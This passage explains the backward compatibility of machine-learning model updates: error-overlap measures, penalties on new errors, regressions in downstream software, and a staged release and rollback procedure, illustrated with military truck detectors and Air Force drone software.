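That score is close to the worst possible, although it sounds high. The new model makes only 70 errors, so it can fail on at most 70 of the cases the old model got right. Compatibility therefore could not have been below 92 per cent. A new model whose errors were unrelated to the old one's would also score about 93 per cent. Any model this accurate would meet a contractual requirement of "at least 90 per cent compatibility", even if the supplier made no effort to preserve the old model's successes.

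Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, recommend a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. Here it is 10 ÷ 70, or 14 per cent, so the operator has had no reason to expect six out of seven of the new model's errors.

Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when the task and data have not changed. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Over 25 such pairs, the second model was correct on an average of 94.5 per cent of the cases the first had got right. Engineers should measure this baseline for their own component before they attribute every new error to new training data.

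A small update can still be unsafe. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports new-error rates of more than 60 per cent in some language-model updates, and found more new errors where the gain in performance was smaller. Some of these figures may overstate the problem, because scores for tasks such as summarising a conversation are sensitive to slight changes in wording.

### Penalising new errors during training

A training program adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on cases the old model got right:

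Loss for one case = L + λ × L if the old model was right, and L if it was wrong

L is the ordinary loss, and the developers choose λ. At λ = 0 the old model has no influence, and at λ = 1 an error on a case the old model got right counts double.

Suppose the developers can choose between two candidates, and each error has an ordinary loss of 1. Candidate A is the version with 60 new errors and 10 old ones. Candidate B gets 920 right, with 20 new errors and 60 old ones. Without the penalty on new errors, A has the lower total loss, 70 against 80. At λ = 1, B has the lower loss, 100 against 130, and the two are equal at λ = 0.25. B is slightly less accurate on its own, but the operator who checks low objects would fix its 60 old errors and miss its 20 new ones, so the team would get 980 right with B and 940 with A.

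Bansal and colleagues simulated updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible models. Adding a penalty for new errors let developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility, and some updates improved both.

The penalty has a serious weakness for the trucks, because it protects a correctly labelled bush as strongly as a correctly labelled soldier. Developers could address this by using a larger λ for people near the lane. Bad training data can also undermine the penalty. When Srivastava and colleagues added pictures of cars labelled as trucks and trucks labelled as cars, the penalty improved accuracy and compatibility overall, but accuracy on cars and trucks often lagged behind.

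Later methods try to improve the trade-off. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that preserves the margin by which the old model favored the correct label. It greatly reduced new errors on two standard image datasets and kept competitive accuracy, but it requires training an extra model. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes tailoring the penalty to each user, with gains that varied widely between users. That might suit an analyst working alone, but in a convoy, a detector tailored to the operator could surprise the soldiers beside the road.

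### Machines tuned to the old model

Other software can depend on a model's behaviour as closely as a person does. Suppose the route planner treats any "vegetation" label below 90 per cent confidence as a possible person and slows down. The old detector labels 10 of every 1,000 people as vegetation, but eight of those labels fall below 90 per cent, so only two people are in danger. The new detector mislabels six, but five of those labels are above 90 per cent. The update therefore raises the number of people in danger from two to five, even though the detector makes fewer errors and every message is valid.

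Srivastava and colleagues simulated a similar failure in a program that reads characters on receipts and passes the text to a fraud check. The check looks for fake company names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. An update trained on partly mislabelled data raised the program's overall accuracy from 64 to 77 per cent but lowered its accuracy on the digit zero from 89 to 10 per cent. Anyone who checks vehicle numbers against a watch list could have the same problem.

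Engineers can reset the planner's threshold for the new detector, but they need to know how the scores have changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined language models that score research proposals. After one update, 93 per cent of proposals received the same score and 59 per cent of the top-30-per-cent list changed, even though the new model still wrote specific comments on each proposal. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use, with a different action for each result:

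- If the scores have bunched together, do not use the new version.
- If the order of the cases has changed by more than it does between repeated runs of one version, score everything again or keep the old version.
- If the whole scale has merely shifted, recalibrate the scores.

The small test can understate the effect of an update. In that test, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 placed the proposal on different sides of the threshold in 12.5 per cent of cases. In a larger test they did so in 33 per cent, which recalibration reduced to 19 per cent.

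Retraining the downstream software may not be enough either. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) replaced a model that estimates distance from a pair of cameras with one that was more accurate on its own test, then retrained the detectors that use its output. Car detection got about one point worse on a 100-point scale, probably because the new model was less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. The score of one of the two pedestrian detectors fell from 34 to 28. The new distance model did improve pedestrian detection when the researchers trained the detectors only on people within 20 metres, the same range they used for scoring. Testing the whole chain would reveal such a drop, but engineers may have to change how they train the downstream model to fix it.

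### A release procedure

The figures in this table are invented for the truck detector.

| Step | What the team does | When to hold the release |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Runs the new version on 300 separate pictures of people whom the old version labelled correctly | Any of them gets another label |
| Trial beside the old version | Runs both versions on live video for two weeks, while the planner uses only the old one | The new version is worse in dust or any other listed condition |
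| Repeat test with operators | Puts experienced crews in a simulator with the new version | They let more wrong labels through than before |
| Notice of changed behaviour | Gives operators and soldiers one page and a few video clips | Readers cannot predict what a truck will now do |
| Retraining | Has crews practise the situations that have changed | Crews still act on the old pattern |
| Way back | Stores the old detector and its planner settings on every truck | A crew cannot restore them within ten minutes |

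The number of regression pictures limits what a clean result can prove. If the new version failed on 1 per cent of such people, a test on 300 pictures would still find no failures about 5 per cent of the time. Testers should also look for what any new errors have in common. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, one update improved accuracy on both positive and negative reviews but reduced it on comedies. Separate scores for positive and negative reviews would not have revealed the drop on comedies.

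Replaying recorded pictures works well for testing an updated detector, which labels whatever the camera sees, but less well for software that chooses where to look or drive. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, studied programs that zoom in on parts of a computer screen before clicking. Showing a new model the zoomed views its predecessor had chosen took few resources, and fell short mainly in the 4 to 18 per cent of tasks where none of those views contained the target. No program clearly switched from helpful to harmful, so the study cannot show whether such a replay would catch a bad update. A new route planner needs to be tested in a simulator, because it would drive to places the old recordings don't cover.

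Running both versions side by side saves labelling work. In the 1,000-object example, people could concentrate on the about 150 objects where the versions disagree and check a small sample of the rest for errors that both versions make. This trial cannot show how soldiers will react to the new version, because the trucks still behave as before.

The simulator test should include crews who know the old version, because newcomers have no habits for the update to disrupt. The drop in the experienced crews' performance during their first session measures the effect of the surprise, and the time they take to recover indicates how much retraining others will need.

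The notice has to counter people's tendency to assume that updates help. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a simulated agent that moved around a grid, and told them that updates could make it better or worse. Some people then saw the old and new versions on the board they had just corrected. When the update was harmful overall, they chose the better version only 42 per cent of the time. People who saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 73 per cent of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking crews whether they like a notice is a poor test of whether it works.

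For the trucks, the notice might read: "The detector now recognises most people who are kneeling. It sometimes mistakes people carrying boxes for vehicles. Trucks still start to slow at 15 metres." The clips should include the worst new errors, which a supplier may be reluctant to show. Users can learn from a good notice how behaviour has changed, but not why, so part of what Hatherley (2025) calls update opacity in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* remains.

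Hatherley also warns that copies of a model diverge when sites update them separately. Mixed versions within one convoy would be worse, because a soldier cannot see which version an approaching truck is running. An army that wants a gradual release should update whole convoys at a time.

A rollback must restore the detector and the planner settings together, or the trucks will run a combination that nobody has tested. Rolling back also brings back the old faults, and crews who have adapted to the new version need another notice.

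The evidence is weak for updating a model but still sending the riskiest cases to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this with small language models, sending 10 per cent of cases to the old version. Of three examples they highlight, only one gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The best signal for identifying risky cases differed between tasks and updates, and they chose it after seeing the results.

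### Continual updates to drone software

This procedure could take weeks, while the US Air Force wants to improve the software of its uncrewed jets continually. Col. Timothy Helfrich told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the first version is only a starting point and that the programme should be able to respond to operators "every single day", though this need not mean daily releases. A US Air Force announcement quotes another official, Dennis D'Angelo, on upgrading weapons "at the speed of modern software". The architecture that makes fast updates possible, A-GRA, protects the aircraft's basic flight safety but does nothing to keep a pilot's expectations up to date.

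There are strong reasons to update quickly. If an enemy discovers that a detector misses people under a certain kind of netting, they can exploit that flaw until the old version is replaced. Frequent updates also suit the Air Force's experimental unit, whose pilots are there to find the software's limits and expect it to change.

A front-line pilot needs time to learn what the software will do. Suppose a pilot flies with the drone three times a week and needs ten flights to learn how a new version behaves. If updates come every four weeks, the pilot is still learning the new version on ten of every 12 flights. If they come every six months, that falls to ten of every 78, and if they come weekly, the pilot never catches up. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that training time in military settings may be limited. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer,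 wants pilots to be able to judge the software's inputs and outputs intuitively. Pilots need repetition to develop that intuition, and frequent updates make it hard to get.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by setting the release schedule separately from the training schedule. They can collect data and train new versions every day, but give squadrons a frozen version at fixed intervals. A change with no noticeable effect outside the software, such as calculating the same route faster, could go out after the regression test and the side-by-side trial. Any change to separation, braking or the response to an order should wait for the full procedure.

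Urgent faults need a quicker response, and a temporary operating limit is often better than hurried retraining. If the truck detector starts to miss people under netting, a commander can quickly limit the trucks to 5 kilometres an hour, an order everyone on the road can understand. This gives the developers time to test the repair. A jet in combat may have no such safe limit, and its commander may have to choose between a known fault and an update whose new errors nobody has found. A pilot who gets the update should at first treat it like an unfamiliar wingman, keeping more distance and giving simpler orders.
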